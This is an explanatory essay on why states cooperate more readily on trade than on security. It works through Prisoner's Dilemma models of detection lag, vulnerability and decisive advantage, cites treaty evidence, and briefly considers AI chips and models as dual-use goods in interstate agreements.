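# Why institutions foster economic cooperation more readily than security cooperation, and what this means for AI

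## What does it mean to say that economic cooperation is easier than security cooperation?

Scholars of international relations have long held that governments make agreements more readily, and under more elaborate rules, about economic matters such as tariffs and exchange rates than about military ones such as missiles and troop numbers. The usual explanation is that a government whose trading partner cheats loses some income and soon finds out, while one whose military rival cheats may find out too late to respond. Political scientists developed this idea in the early 1980s, when several of them used game theory to study how states cooperate with nobody to enforce their promises. Charles Lipson's *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984) set out the version that later writers argue with.

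### Anarchy, institutions and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In this literature, "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states, not that there is chaos. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that states therefore cannot hand over final control of their own conduct, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. A firm that breaks a contract can expect a court to make it pay, whereas a state that breaks a treaty faces only what other states choose to do about it.

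States nevertheless build institutions, which are lasting sets of rules, with or without an organisation, that shape what states expect of one another. The older word is "regime". Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) uses a definition that a group of scholars had agreed at a conference. Under that definition, a regime is the shared beliefs, standards of conduct, specific rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, that lead governments to expect the same things of one another in an issue area, meaning a group of questions they negotiate together. The standard example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization.

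Keohane also distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each government pursues its own policy without considering the others and happens to help them. In cooperation, governments adjust policies that would otherwise conflict. Trade requires cooperation even among friendly countries. Consumers gain from cheap imports, but the industries that lose out press for protection, which shifts costs onto foreigners. So nobody in this debate thinks economic cooperation is easier because governments have no economic conflicts.

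The standard model of the problem is a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states each choose whether to cooperate (for example, by limiting tariffs or missile numbers) or to defect, which means breaking cooperation or failing to return it, openly or in secret. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table gives the payoff to the first state.

| | The other state cooperates | The other state defects |
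|---|---|---|
| **The first state cooperates** | R: mutual cooperation | S: being cheated |
| **The first state defects** | T: cheating a cooperator | P: mutual defection |

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. If the other state cooperates, the first state does better by defecting, because T is greater than R. If the other state defects, the first state still does better by defecting, because P is greater than S. The other state reasons in the same way, so both defect and get P, although both would have preferred R. Promising beforehand does not help, since each side still gains by breaking its word. Lipson points out that if a player felt morally bound to keep a promise, its payoffs would be different and it would no longer be playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

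Cooperation becomes more likely when the same states face the same choice repeatedly. Lipson relies on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who studied a strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the other side's last move. Against that strategy, a state that cheats gets T once and then P for as long as it keeps cheating, when it could have had R every time. If governments care enough about later rounds, the one-time gain is smaller than the later losses. If there is only one round, there are no later gains to lose, and defection is again the best choice. Lipson adds that tit for tat works only if retaliation is prompt, which requires the victim to notice the cheating and still be able to retaliate.

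Institutions help with some of this, even without a world government. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, write that institutions can provide information, make deals easier to negotiate, make commitments more credible, help states settle on one of several possible bargains, and make it easier for states to reciprocate.

### Lipson's thesis

Lipson asked why some issues allow extensive regulation and others do not, a question that students of the world economy had mostly overlooked. Lipson thought the difference in subject matter was not enough to explain why governments had built such different institutions for economics and security, and looked for a theoretical reason in the kinds of strategic interaction typical of each, including the expectations involved.

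Anarchy cannot explain why economic cooperation is easier than security cooperation. It is a necessary condition of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe. But Lipson calls it misleading to stress anarchy exclusively, because the world economy is also anarchic and yet has extensive cooperation. The explanation has to be something that differs between the two areas.

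Economic and security cooperation can both produce joint gains. Two rivals that both cut their arsenals save money and may lower the risk of war, much as two trading partners that both cut tariffs gain. The Prisoner's Dilemma can describe either pair. Lipson argues that the difference is in what happens when one side cooperates and the other doesn't. In security, the loss can be immediate and grave, and poor monitoring of the other side is far riskier than in economic cooperation.

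An example shows how the two features work together. Suppose a state keeps its side of a tariff agreement while its partner quietly puts up new barriers. Exporters lose sales and complain to their ministry, the ministry investigates, and after some months the government raises its own tariffs. The lost sales hurt, but the state can still retaliate. Suppose instead that the agreement limits missiles and the partner secretly exceeds the limit. If the honest state finds out early, it can build more missiles too. If it finds out late, the partner may already have enough to win a war or dictate terms, which would leave the honest state unable to retaliate.

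When Lipson wrote, opponents of SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, had stressed how hard it would be to check Soviet compliance. Lipson attributed the difficulty to the characteristics of particular weapons, the wording of the treaty, and the limits of remote surveillance without on-site inspection. Economic policy can also be hard to observe. Governments publish their tariffs, but a subsidy or an awkward product standard can keep foreign goods out just as well and is harder to spot. In Lipson's view, a major accomplishment of the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations of the 1970s, was to make such barriers more visible to foreign producers. This suggests that trade is transparent partly because negotiators made it so.

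Lipson argues that expectations are steadier in economic matters because the stakes are lower and governments can see more of what their partners are doing. Lipson quotes the philosopher Brian Barry, who wrote that economic matters leave "a good deal of room for stable expectations". A government that can survive a betrayal can risk cooperating first. If its partner reciprocates, each has some reason to expect the same next time, and continual trade and lending give them repeated occasions to cooperate. It also helps that particular ministries and agencies control a country's part in each institution, so the same offices deal with their foreign counterparts on the same subject year after year. Lipson thinks this strengthens the ties within an issue over time but weakens connections between issues.

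In security, expectations of hostility can reinforce themselves. A rival's new weapons may be for defence, but a cautious government cannot count on it. Lipson notes that suspicion is hardest to allay when people believe that attack has the advantage over defence. Lipson saw this in the nuclear rivalry of the time, when cooperation on strategic weapons became more difficult as each side grew more afraid of a pre-emptive strike, just when the two sides needed it most.

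The economic half of the thesis has exceptions. The main one Lipson names occurred on 15 August 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, breaking the promise on which the postwar monetary system rested. Other governments learned of the decision only after it had been carried out. Lipson says that such exceptions come mainly from monetary affairs. A government can change a currency's value in an evening, while a tariff takes effect one shipment at a time, so the speed of an economic act depends on the kind of act it is.

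Robert Jervis, a scholar of security, describes the best case for cooperation as one in which a state will not suffer greatly if others exploit it but will lose a great deal in the long run if cooperation breaks down. Lipson borrows this description and writes that such situations "are more common, I think, in economic issues". As the "I think" shows, this is an informed judgement, and the article's argument depends on its being right.

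### A difference of kind or of degree?

Lipson took these conditions from Jervis (1978), *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. Jervis used the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others brings little gain, mutual cooperation brings large gains, its failure does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. These conditions apply equally to economic and military issues, so cooperation would be more likely on a military issue that met them than on an economic issue that didn't. Jervis also argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over offence.

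In a 1982 article, Jervis gave three reasons why security regimes are so rare: security concerns are competitive by nature, mistakes in security can have severe consequences, and a state has trouble telling how much security it has or needs. A finance ministry can estimate what a tariff costs, but no ministry can measure how safe its country is, so it is hard to say when a state has enough arms to agree to stop acquiring more. Jervis found at least one working security regime, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars showed restraint because they expected the others to do the same. He did not count relations between the United States and the Soviet Union as a regime, because their rules had little influence independent of the two governments' power and interests.

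Yet Jervis also suggested that cooperation may depend on how sharply interests conflict, whatever the subject. Some security questions divide governments less than some economic ones do, and security researchers tend to study the cases where conflict is worst. If so, the contrast comes partly from which cases researchers choose. Comparing nuclear arms races with tariff rounds will make security cooperation look hopeless, but comparing rules for preventing collisions between warships with currency wars might not.

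Keohane's evidence, by contrast, was economic. The case chapters of *After Hegemony* cover the economic order that the United States led after 1945 and the oil-consuming countries' efforts to cooperate between 1974 and 1981. Keohane argued that such arrangements could outlive American dominance, partly because institutions are easier to maintain than to create. That result is important for trade and money, but because the theory was developed from economic cases, it leaves open how far it applies to security. Keohane knew that the two subjects overlap. The book quotes Adam Smith, a great critic of trade restrictions, who nonetheless defended the Navigation Acts, England's restrictions on foreign shipping, because they served the navy and he thought defence mattered more than wealth.

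In 1985, Axelrod and Keohane treated the difference as one of degree. They accepted Lipson's observation that economic relations are typically more institutionalised than military ones, but denied that the two therefore need separate theories. The collection they contributed to was meant partly to show that one framework could help explain both. A decade later, the realist John Mearsheimer described institutionalist theory as resting on a division between economics and security and applying mainly to economics. Keohane and Martin replied that some institutionalists had said so but most had not, and that they themselves saw no clean line. They argued that institutions ought to be very useful in security when they supply information about rivals. Realists, who explain world politics chiefly through power and the search for survival, say that states in an uncertain world must prepare for the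 worst. But doing so is expensive, and a government with better information about its rivals can do less of it.

The reply shows that security institutions would be valuable, but not that states will agree to them. The facts that would reassure a rival are often the ones military planners most want to keep secret.

Some realists still see the difference between economic and security cooperation as closer to one of kind than of degree. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete for the means to security. Jervis held that this pressure varies with the balance between attack and defence, but Rosato considers that a poorer guide than a theory based on the structure of the international system. If Rosato is right, institutions can do less to foster military cooperation between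 great powers than Axelrod and Keohane hoped. Some cooperation would still be possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while competing during the Cold War.

The arguments fit better with the view that economic and security cooperation differ in degree rather than in kind. Lipson's reasons for the difference are the size of the loss and the quality of monitoring, and both vary by degree. "Economic" and "security" are then rough labels for where an issue usually falls on these scales, and they will mislead whenever an issue labeled as one has the payoffs typical of the other.

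### Three versions of the claim

"Easier" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The claim can mean that governments make fewer agreements about security than about economics. This reading is closest to Jervis, who wrote about why security regimes are hard to establish. However, countries trade in thousands of goods and have far more occasions to make a trade agreement than an arms agreement, so a raw count would favour economics even if every attempt had the same chance of success. The absence of an agreement is also hard to interpret, because two governments may have wanted a deal but feared cheating, as Lipson's thesis requires, or they may have had nothing to gain from one.

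The claim can mean that security agreements are shallower, requiring little that states would not have done anyway. Negotiators who fear betrayal can protect themselves by agreeing only to terms that their country could survive the other side breaking. Security treaties might then be numerous and still change very little. To test this version of the claim, researchers must estimate what each government would have done without the treaty, which is much harder than counting signatures.

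It can also mean that security agreements are harder to keep, so that states break them or leave them more often. Lipson's thesis does not clearly predict this, though many readers take it to be his point. Because a broken arms agreement is so dangerous, governments are careful about which ones they sign. If they sign only those they expect to hold, security agreements could have a better compliance record than trade agreements, whose members can tolerate frequent small violations. A good compliance record would therefore not refute Lipson, just as a long list of treaties would not refute the charge that they are shallow. The mechanism most directly affects how many agreements governments reach and how much they dare to put in them.

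Artificial intelligence is a hard case for all three versions because it is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The chips that train a model to translate documents or design drugs can also train one to pick out targets in satellite images. A model that writes software for a bank can write it for an army, and the company that sells the model may not know how it is being used. When two governments negotiate over such chips or models, they are bargaining over both export earnings and military strength. If one of them cheats, it might take some sales from the other or gain an edge in war, and the two kinds of cheating can look alike from the outside.

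## Why do a larger loss and slower detection make cooperation harder?

Lipson attributed the difficulty of security cooperation to the harm that cheating does and the time it takes to notice. Putting numbers on the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that slow detection makes cheating more tempting. A large loss from being cheated doesn't change that temptation, but it makes a state afraid to cooperate with a partner it does not fully trust.

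Suppose that in each round a government scores 5 for cheating a cooperator (T), 3 for mutual cooperation (R), 1 for mutual defection (P) and 0 for being cheated (S). The discount factor d is the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 now when it comes in the next round and 8.1 when it comes in the round after that. A government that expects to lose office soon, or expects the agreement to collapse for some other reason, has a lower d. These numbers are illustrative and are not taken from the scholars discussed here or from any real treaty.

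### Prompt retaliation

Suppose also that each state cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, a rule that game theorists call the grim trigger. It is harsher than tit for tat and easier to calculate with. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, and those payoffs, weighted by how far off they are, add up to 3/(1 − d). A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

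d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A government with a d of 0.9 is well above this threshold, since honesty is worth 30 to it and cheating only 14.

The victim's payoff, S, does not appear in the condition because a government deciding whether to cheat compares its payoffs from cheating and from keeping its word, and it is not the victim in either case. The threshold would be 0.5 whether S were −50 or −5,000.

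Under tit for tat, S does matter, but a worse S makes cheating less attractive. A state that cheats can win its partner back by cooperating for one round while the partner retaliates, which means accepting S once. This is unprofitable if d is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 0.67 with these payoffs. A worse S lowers this threshold because the cheat loses more in the round when it makes amends. The size of the loss therefore cannot explain why a state would be tempted to break an agreement.

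### Slow detection

The threshold of 0.5 applies if the victim responds in the next round. If the response takes k rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of those rounds before its payoff falls to 1, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds before the victim responds (k) | Lowest d at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A government with a d of 0.9 would keep an agreement with a detection lag of six rounds but break one with a lag of seven. This illustrates Lipson's concern with monitoring, since the same two governments, with the same payoffs and patience, can sustain one agreement but not another because violations of the second take longer to detect.

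Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived a condition of the same form for states that interact continuously. In that model, an agreement is enforceable if the detection lag multiplied by the rate at which governments discount the future stays below a limit that depends on the payoffs. Halving the lag helps as much as halving the discount rate. A government can do little to make its rival more patient, but it can sometimes shorten the lag, for example by launching a satellite. The payoffs include a loss for the state that cooperates alone, but the limit doesn't depend on that loss here either.

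The lag includes the time a state needs to respond as well as the time it needs to detect cheating. If a state spots a rival's forbidden weapon on the first day but needs five years to build its own, the rival still has the advantage for five years. A government can usually raise a tariff much faster than it can build a missile force, so the lag would be shorter in trade even if inspectors could monitor trade and weapons equally well.

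Uneven terms make cooperation harder still. Suppose an agreement gives one state 4 per round and the other 2, instead of 3 each. The state with the worse terms now needs a d of 0.75 when detection is prompt, and 0.93 when it takes four rounds. Fearon finds more generally that an even division is easiest to enforce between states of equal power, because under an uneven one the state with "the raw end of the deal" has more reason to renege. A weaker state will accept worse terms, since it would suffer more without an agreement.

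### The loss from being cheated

These calculations assume that each state knows the other will cooperate as long as cheating isn't in its interest. Governments are rarely so sure, because a partner may have hidden aims or may value the future less than it claims.

Let p be the chance that the partner is honest, meaning that it follows the grim trigger, and suppose that otherwise it will always defect. For a state with a d of 0.9, cooperating with an honest partner is worth 30, while defecting from the start would bring only 14. If the partner turns out to be a cheat, the state that tried cooperation gets S in the first round and then 1 per round, worth S + 9 in total, when it could have had 10 by never trusting the partner at all. So trying cooperation gains 16 if the partner is honest and loses P − S if it isn't. It is worth trying when

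p ≥ (P − S)/(P − S + 16)

A 6% chance that its partner is honest is enough for the state to cooperate when S is 0, but it needs a 76% chance when S is −50. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder, because the victim suffers the loss in every round until it responds, and an honest partner would be just as slow to punish the state's own cheating. The table shows how high p has to be in each case.

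| Payoff from being cheated (S) | Response after one round | Response after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 36% |
| −10 | 41% | 86% |
| −50 | 76% | 97% |

Vulnerability thus makes cooperation harder when governments doubt each other. Two honest governments, both patient enough to keep a security agreement, may never make one because neither is 97% sure that the other is honest. They might sign a trade agreement on much weaker evidence of good faith.

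More patience helps here too. Raising d to 0.99 increases the gain from an honest partner from 16 to 196. When S is −50 and detection is prompt, this lowers the required chance that the partner is honest from 76% to 21%. Patience helps only if the state survives being cheated, since otherwise it has no later rounds to gain from.

Jervis had already argued that the fear of exploitation "most strongly drives the security dilemma". He also noticed that a state that would lose little from being exploited can wait to see what its rival does, instead of having to choose at the same moment.

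His example is Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with a stable government, could stay out of minor disturbances on the Continent until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on every side and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so by the time it could be certain of a threat, it would already be in grave danger. It therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, but Britain rejected this claim.

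The difficulty of cooperating depends on the loss that leaders expect, and they often disagree about how large it would be. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while its supporters expected catastrophe. Two officials who agreed about Soviet intentions could still have taken opposite sides because they disagreed about S.

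### When a single defection settles the contest

Retaliation deters cheating only if the victim can still retaliate. Let q be the chance that one defection gives the cheat a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other side can no longer catch up or hit back. Suppose that a cheat who gets this far collects 5 in every later round, whatever the victim does. With the victim otherwise responding in the next round, the condition for cooperation becomes

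d(1 − q) ≥ 0.5

For a government with a d of 0.9, cooperation fails once q exceeds 0.44. Above 0.5 it fails for every government, however patient, because patience also raises the value of permanent dominance. These limits depend heavily on the value of dominance. If dominance brings 10 per round instead of 5, cooperation fails above a q of 0.20 for a government with a d of 0.9, and above 0.22 for every government.

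Slower detection gives a cheating government more chances to gain a decisive advantage before the victim responds, so a per-round risk that is tolerable with quick inspections can rule out an agreement with slow ones. Suppose dominance is again worth 5 per round and the cheat has four rounds before the victim responds, with a new chance of decisive advantage in each. A government with a d of 0.9 will then keep the agreement only if that chance is below 7% per round. With a one-round lag, the chance could be as high as 44%.

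Fearon gives civil war as an example. A faction that takes control of the government under a peace settlement may be able to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, so their threat to resume fighting no longer restrains it. The problem can also develop more slowly, even when everyone keeps the agreement, if one partner gains more than the other and later uses the added strength to extort concessions. Fearon points out that unequal gains block a deal only when the stronger partner cannot credibly promise restraint and the two cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them.

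In most trade agreements q is close to zero, because a government that imposes illegal tariffs does not stop its partner from doing the same. In military agreements q varies much more. If the first country with far more capable AI could dominate the rest, as some people think, then q is high for AI.

### Offence, defence and the security dilemma

In a military agreement, the size of the loss and the value of q depend partly on the weapons. Jervis proposed asking whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell attacking forces from defending ones.

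Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis separates the cost of arms from the question of whether to strike first. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. If a state is also better off waiting for an attack than striking first, a crisis is less likely to turn into a war.

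| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case: states that want only safety arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can become fairly safe without frightening one another much |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | States can arm without alarming others, but aggression may pay; offensive preparations give warning | The safest case: defence works, and a would-be attacker gives itself away |

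As its leaders saw it, Europe before 1914 was close to the most dangerous case. They had seen Bismarck win short, decisive wars and expected the next war to be similar, so they collected allies in advance, matched one another's arms quickly, and felt pressed to attack first once war seemed likely. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. In the terms used above, they greatly overestimated q.

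Nuclear weapons show that q need not be high even when the possible loss is terrible. No state can defend its cities against them, but a state can still retaliate if enough of its missiles would survive a first strike. Jervis treats this as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. When both sides also have large stocks, each can ignore anything short of a drastic increase in the other's forces. A small violation of a limit on such weapons would then gain the cheat very little, which may help explain how two hostile powers could sign treaties on their most destructive weapons.

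When states can tell offensive from defensive forces, they have advance warning of an attack, and a government can show that it is not planning one by buying only defensive weapons. But many weapons are hard to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. In the early 1980s, Lipson notes, the Reagan administration described its new land-based missiles as a way to catch up in deterrence, while critics saw a potential first-strike weapon. Jervis still thought some distinctions were possible. Fixed fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour, and most delegations at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker.

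The balance is easier to judge afterwards than in advance. Governments misread it before both world wars, and Jervis could not say whether the conventional weapons of the 1970s favoured offence or defence. It is therefore a weak predictor of which agreements will succeed. But it explains why a military issue may be easy to regulate at one time and nearly impossible at another, which a fixed distinction between economics and security could not.

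### What institutions can change

Each quantity in these calculations gives an institution something to work on, and each has its own obstacle.

| Quantity | What an institution can do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag (k) | Require reports, arrange inspections, forbid interference with satellites | Governments fear that inspectors will spy |
| Loss from being cheated (P − S) | Divide a bargain into stages; leave each side able to defend itself | A well-protected state may use its safety to harm others |
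| Chance that the partner is honest (p) | Keep a record of each member's conduct | Leaders and their aims change |
| Chance of decisive advantage (q) | Ban or cap the weapons best suited to surprise attack | Many weapons serve both attack and defence |
| Weight of the future (d) | Hold regular meetings under rules that members expect to last | Members bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer |

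The easiest remedy is to divide a bargain into stages. The state that faces an S of −50 needs to be 76% sure of its partner. If the first round is a trial in which every payoff is a tenth of its normal size, the state loses about 5 instead of 51 if it is cheated, and it needs to be only 22% sure. Jervis, who took the idea from the strategist Thomas Schelling, thought that conflict between peaceful states would be much more common if international politics did not usually consist of small transactions. However, a cheat could cooperate in the trial and defect as soon as the stakes rise, so the stakes must not rise too abruptly between stages. Staging works for tariffs, which a state can cut product by product, but it does not help when the risk cannot be divided, as when a state would have to reveal the location of its only hidden submarine.

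Early warning shortens the lag. Fearon describes how monitoring shaped arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet government refused on-site inspection because it didn't believe American assurances that inspectors would not spy. The two governments negotiated for six years over a complete ban on nuclear tests but couldn't agree on inspections. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, since each could easily detect the other's atmospheric tests and resume its own. By the end of the decade, satellites could watch missile sites, and talks on limiting missiles became possible.

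Jervis points out that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a peaceful government will stay peaceful. States can also trust too much. Lipson quotes Schelling's advice that a state facing a possible enemy should want to be "as confident as the true state of affairs justifies". An institution that reassured its members without giving them better information would lead them to risk the full loss from being cheated without making that loss any less likely.

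States can also limit their exposure. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer if the Soviets protected their missiles against attack, because a rival that does not fear a surprise strike has less reason to strike first. The naval agreements of 1922 between the United States and Japan followed a similar logic. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands other than Hawaii, so that neither could easily attack the other near home. Such arrangements require a government to give up some ability to hurt its rival, which is hard to accept if it may need to threaten that rival later.

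### Harder bargaining

The usual advice from cooperation theory is to make governments care more about later rounds, which is called lengthening the "shadow of the future". Fearon argues that this can also make agreement harder to reach. Before states can enforce a deal, they have to settle on one. Nearly always, several deals would be better for both states than no deal, but the states disagree about which is best. Trade and arms negotiations therefore both involve a dispute over terms, followed by a problem of enforcement, and Fearon rejects the idea that some issues are about bargaining and others about cheating.

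In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two possible agreements, and each prefers a different one. Either can hold out, but both are worse off until one gives in. When both governments care a great deal about the future, they hold out longer, because better terms will benefit them for years and the delay matters less to them.

In Fearon's model, patience delays agreement, even though it would make the agreement easier to enforce. If the better agreement is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, and governments discount the future by 10% a year, Fearon calculates that they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year in the slowest outcome the model allows. Putting a discount rate of 5% into the same formula lowers the chance to 39% and doubles the average wait from one year to two.

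Trade talks can stall even when no government fears that a broken promise would ruin it. In the Kennedy Round, the GATT talks that ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions only just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. During the Uruguay Round in the early 1990s, the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies and let such a deadline pass three times.

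Fearon reads the early Cold War in the same way. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. On this reading, the United States prolonged an expensive arms race mainly because it expected better terms later.

The fear of cheating can still matter. If governments expect an agreement to be unenforceable, they will not negotiate seriously, and researchers who study negotiations will never see the case. Fearon acknowledges this problem, so he looked at two decades of American and Soviet arms control, including the years without serious talks. He found some evidence that poor monitoring had prevented serious bargaining before there were satellites, although he judged disagreement over terms to be the larger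 obstacle.

The bargaining argument also has weaknesses. It assumes only two possible agreements, so neither side can split the difference. In standard bargaining models, states that can make any offer and know each other's interests agree at once. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how much the other would accept, but not necessarily. Fearon also had no direct measure of how much governments value the future. He relied on the broad observation that disputes over lasting settlements, such as borders, often drag on, while short-term deals come quickly.

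Bargaining may also be harder in security for reasons unrelated to cheating. When several states negotiate, one that holds out risks the others going ahead without it. France and Germany used this threat against Britain during talks on the European single market in the 1980s. The threat works well in trade, where a country can often find other partners, but not when two nuclear powers negotiate over their own arsenals, because neither can replace the other. The gap between economic and security cooperation could therefore be real even where fear of cheating explains only part of it.

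Lipson's mechanism still explains which agreements states dare to make and can enforce. A longer lag before cheating is detected makes cheating more attractive, a larger loss raises the amount of trust a state needs, and a high enough chance of decisive advantage defeats cooperation altogether. This applies to tariffs as well as missiles. But arms negotiations can also fail because the two sides disagree about terms, even if they trust each other to comply, so failure alone isn't evidence that the mechanism was at work. Better monitoring should unblock talks that stalled over cheating but do little for talks that stalled over terms. The American and Soviet negotiations on missiles faced both problems. Satellites made serious talks possible, and the two governments then argued over which missiles to count.

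## Does the record of treaties bear the claim out?

If fear of being cheated shapes agreements as Lipson thought, trade treaties should differ from arms treaties. Comparing famous examples is a poor way to test this. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the big nuclear treaties are famous partly because they are unusual, and most treaties are obscure.

### A random sample

Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their treaties. One group of coders judged what problem each agreement had to solve, such as a temptation to cheat. A separate group recorded its clauses, so that neither group's work could influence the other's. Koremenos's earlier paper on the same sample, *What's Left Out and Why?* (2012), breaks the agreements down by issue area and counts those with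 a formal clause for punishing violators.

| Issue area | Agreements in the sample | With a punishment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |

The agreements were sampled separately within each issue area, so the middle column doesn't show how often governments make each kind of treaty. The last column shows that economic agreements are nearly three times as likely as security agreements to have a punishment clause. Koremenos's statistics suggest that this is not because security agreements offer less temptation to cheat. Her estimates imply that an agreement among several states that are tempted to cheat, with no other complication, has about an 80% chance of a punishment clause if it is economic and a little under 50% if it concerns security. These estimates are rough because the sample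 has only eight punishment clauses in security agreements.

Koremenos suggests that the difference lies in whether states will still want to punish a cheat after a violation. The International Coffee Agreements, which began in the early 1960s, set out detailed punishments that used market incentives, so every member except the violator could benefit from carrying them out. But a state that responds to a military violation may have to buy new weapons or risk a war.

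The security figure also depends on a loose definition of a punishment clause. Koremenos includes the right to complain to the UN Security Council, which is how the treaties banning biological weapons and seabed nuclear weapons qualify. Since the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, such clauses do little to restrain the strongest military powers.

States may still punish violations of a treaty that has no punishment clause. Most states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. It has no punishment clause, although cheating could be disastrous. Koremenos argues that governments left the clause out on purpose so that they could treat friends more gently than enemies, and understood that violators might suffer anyway. If so, agreements that lack an expected punishment clause should have more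 dissimilar members. They do when Koremenos compares how democratic the members are on two standard indexes, but not on a third, and their voting in the UN differs only slightly.

The pattern for monitoring is nearly the reverse. In the same sample, 89% of disarmament agreements provide for monitoring, compared with 60% of all agreements and none of the monetary ones. Koremenos also finds that 63% of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, while fewer than a quarter of other security agreements do. So economic institutions are not more elaborate in every respect. Disarmament treaties have elaborate monitoring because hidden violations are dangerous, whereas exchange-rate changes are public as soon as they happen.

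Economic agreements are not especially permanent either, since more than 80% have a fixed term. Governments that cannot foresee how a deal will turn out often accept it only if they can renegotiate later. That option should also ease the hard bargaining over lasting terms that Fearon described. In security, the United States and the Soviet Union likewise had to accept a finite term for the NPT because states without nuclear weapons insisted on one. Across the sample, about half of the agreements set out how to settle disputes, 70% let members withdraw, and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member temporarily set aside its duties.

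All this evidence comes from treaties that exist. An appendix to *The Continent of International Law* argues that findings from such a sample still generalize if the observed agreements are effectively a random subset of those relevant to the question. That assumption is reasonable for many questions about how governments draft treaties, but a sample of signed treaties cannot show how many security agreements the fear of cheating prevented.

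### Agreements that were never made

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why rivals reach so few arms control agreements when they could admit enough inspectors to expose cheating and save the cost of an arms race.

In their model, one state can arm and its rival can monitor it. The rival either takes some costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers a division of whatever the two dispute. The first state chooses whether to let in monitors and whether to try to arm in secret. Under a deal, it gets better offers for as long as nobody catches it arming. If monitoring doesn't affect the military balance, it can be induced to keep the deal when

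d[a + m(1 − a)]V ≥ daG − c

As before, d is the weight of the future, and a is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round. m is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is how much better off a state is if it arms successfully than if it is punished, and c is what a state loses by trying. The left side is the largest reward the rival can offer, multiplied by the chance that cheating forfeits it. If, again for illustration, d is 0.9, V is 0.7, G is 7 and c is 0.1, monitors have to catch 31% of attempts when a is 5% but 82% when a is 10%, so a state that can arm quickly needs much closer watching.

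Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal nothing except cheating, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the rival can respond. With perfect monitoring, the rival learns of a violation at once and responds no more slowly than it would have without a deal, so signing leaves it no worse off. This qualifies the argument about large losses, because the agreement may not make a military defeat more likely, however terrible that defeat would be. But the model assumes that states arm in small steps, and the result would be less reassuring if one undetected step could bring a decisive advantage.

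Inspectors who visit a base to check that it holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. This is the disclosure problem, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring must be close enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learnt than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Trade inspectors may learn a firm's secrets, but they are less likely to learn how to defeat an army, so the problem should usually be milder in economic agreements.

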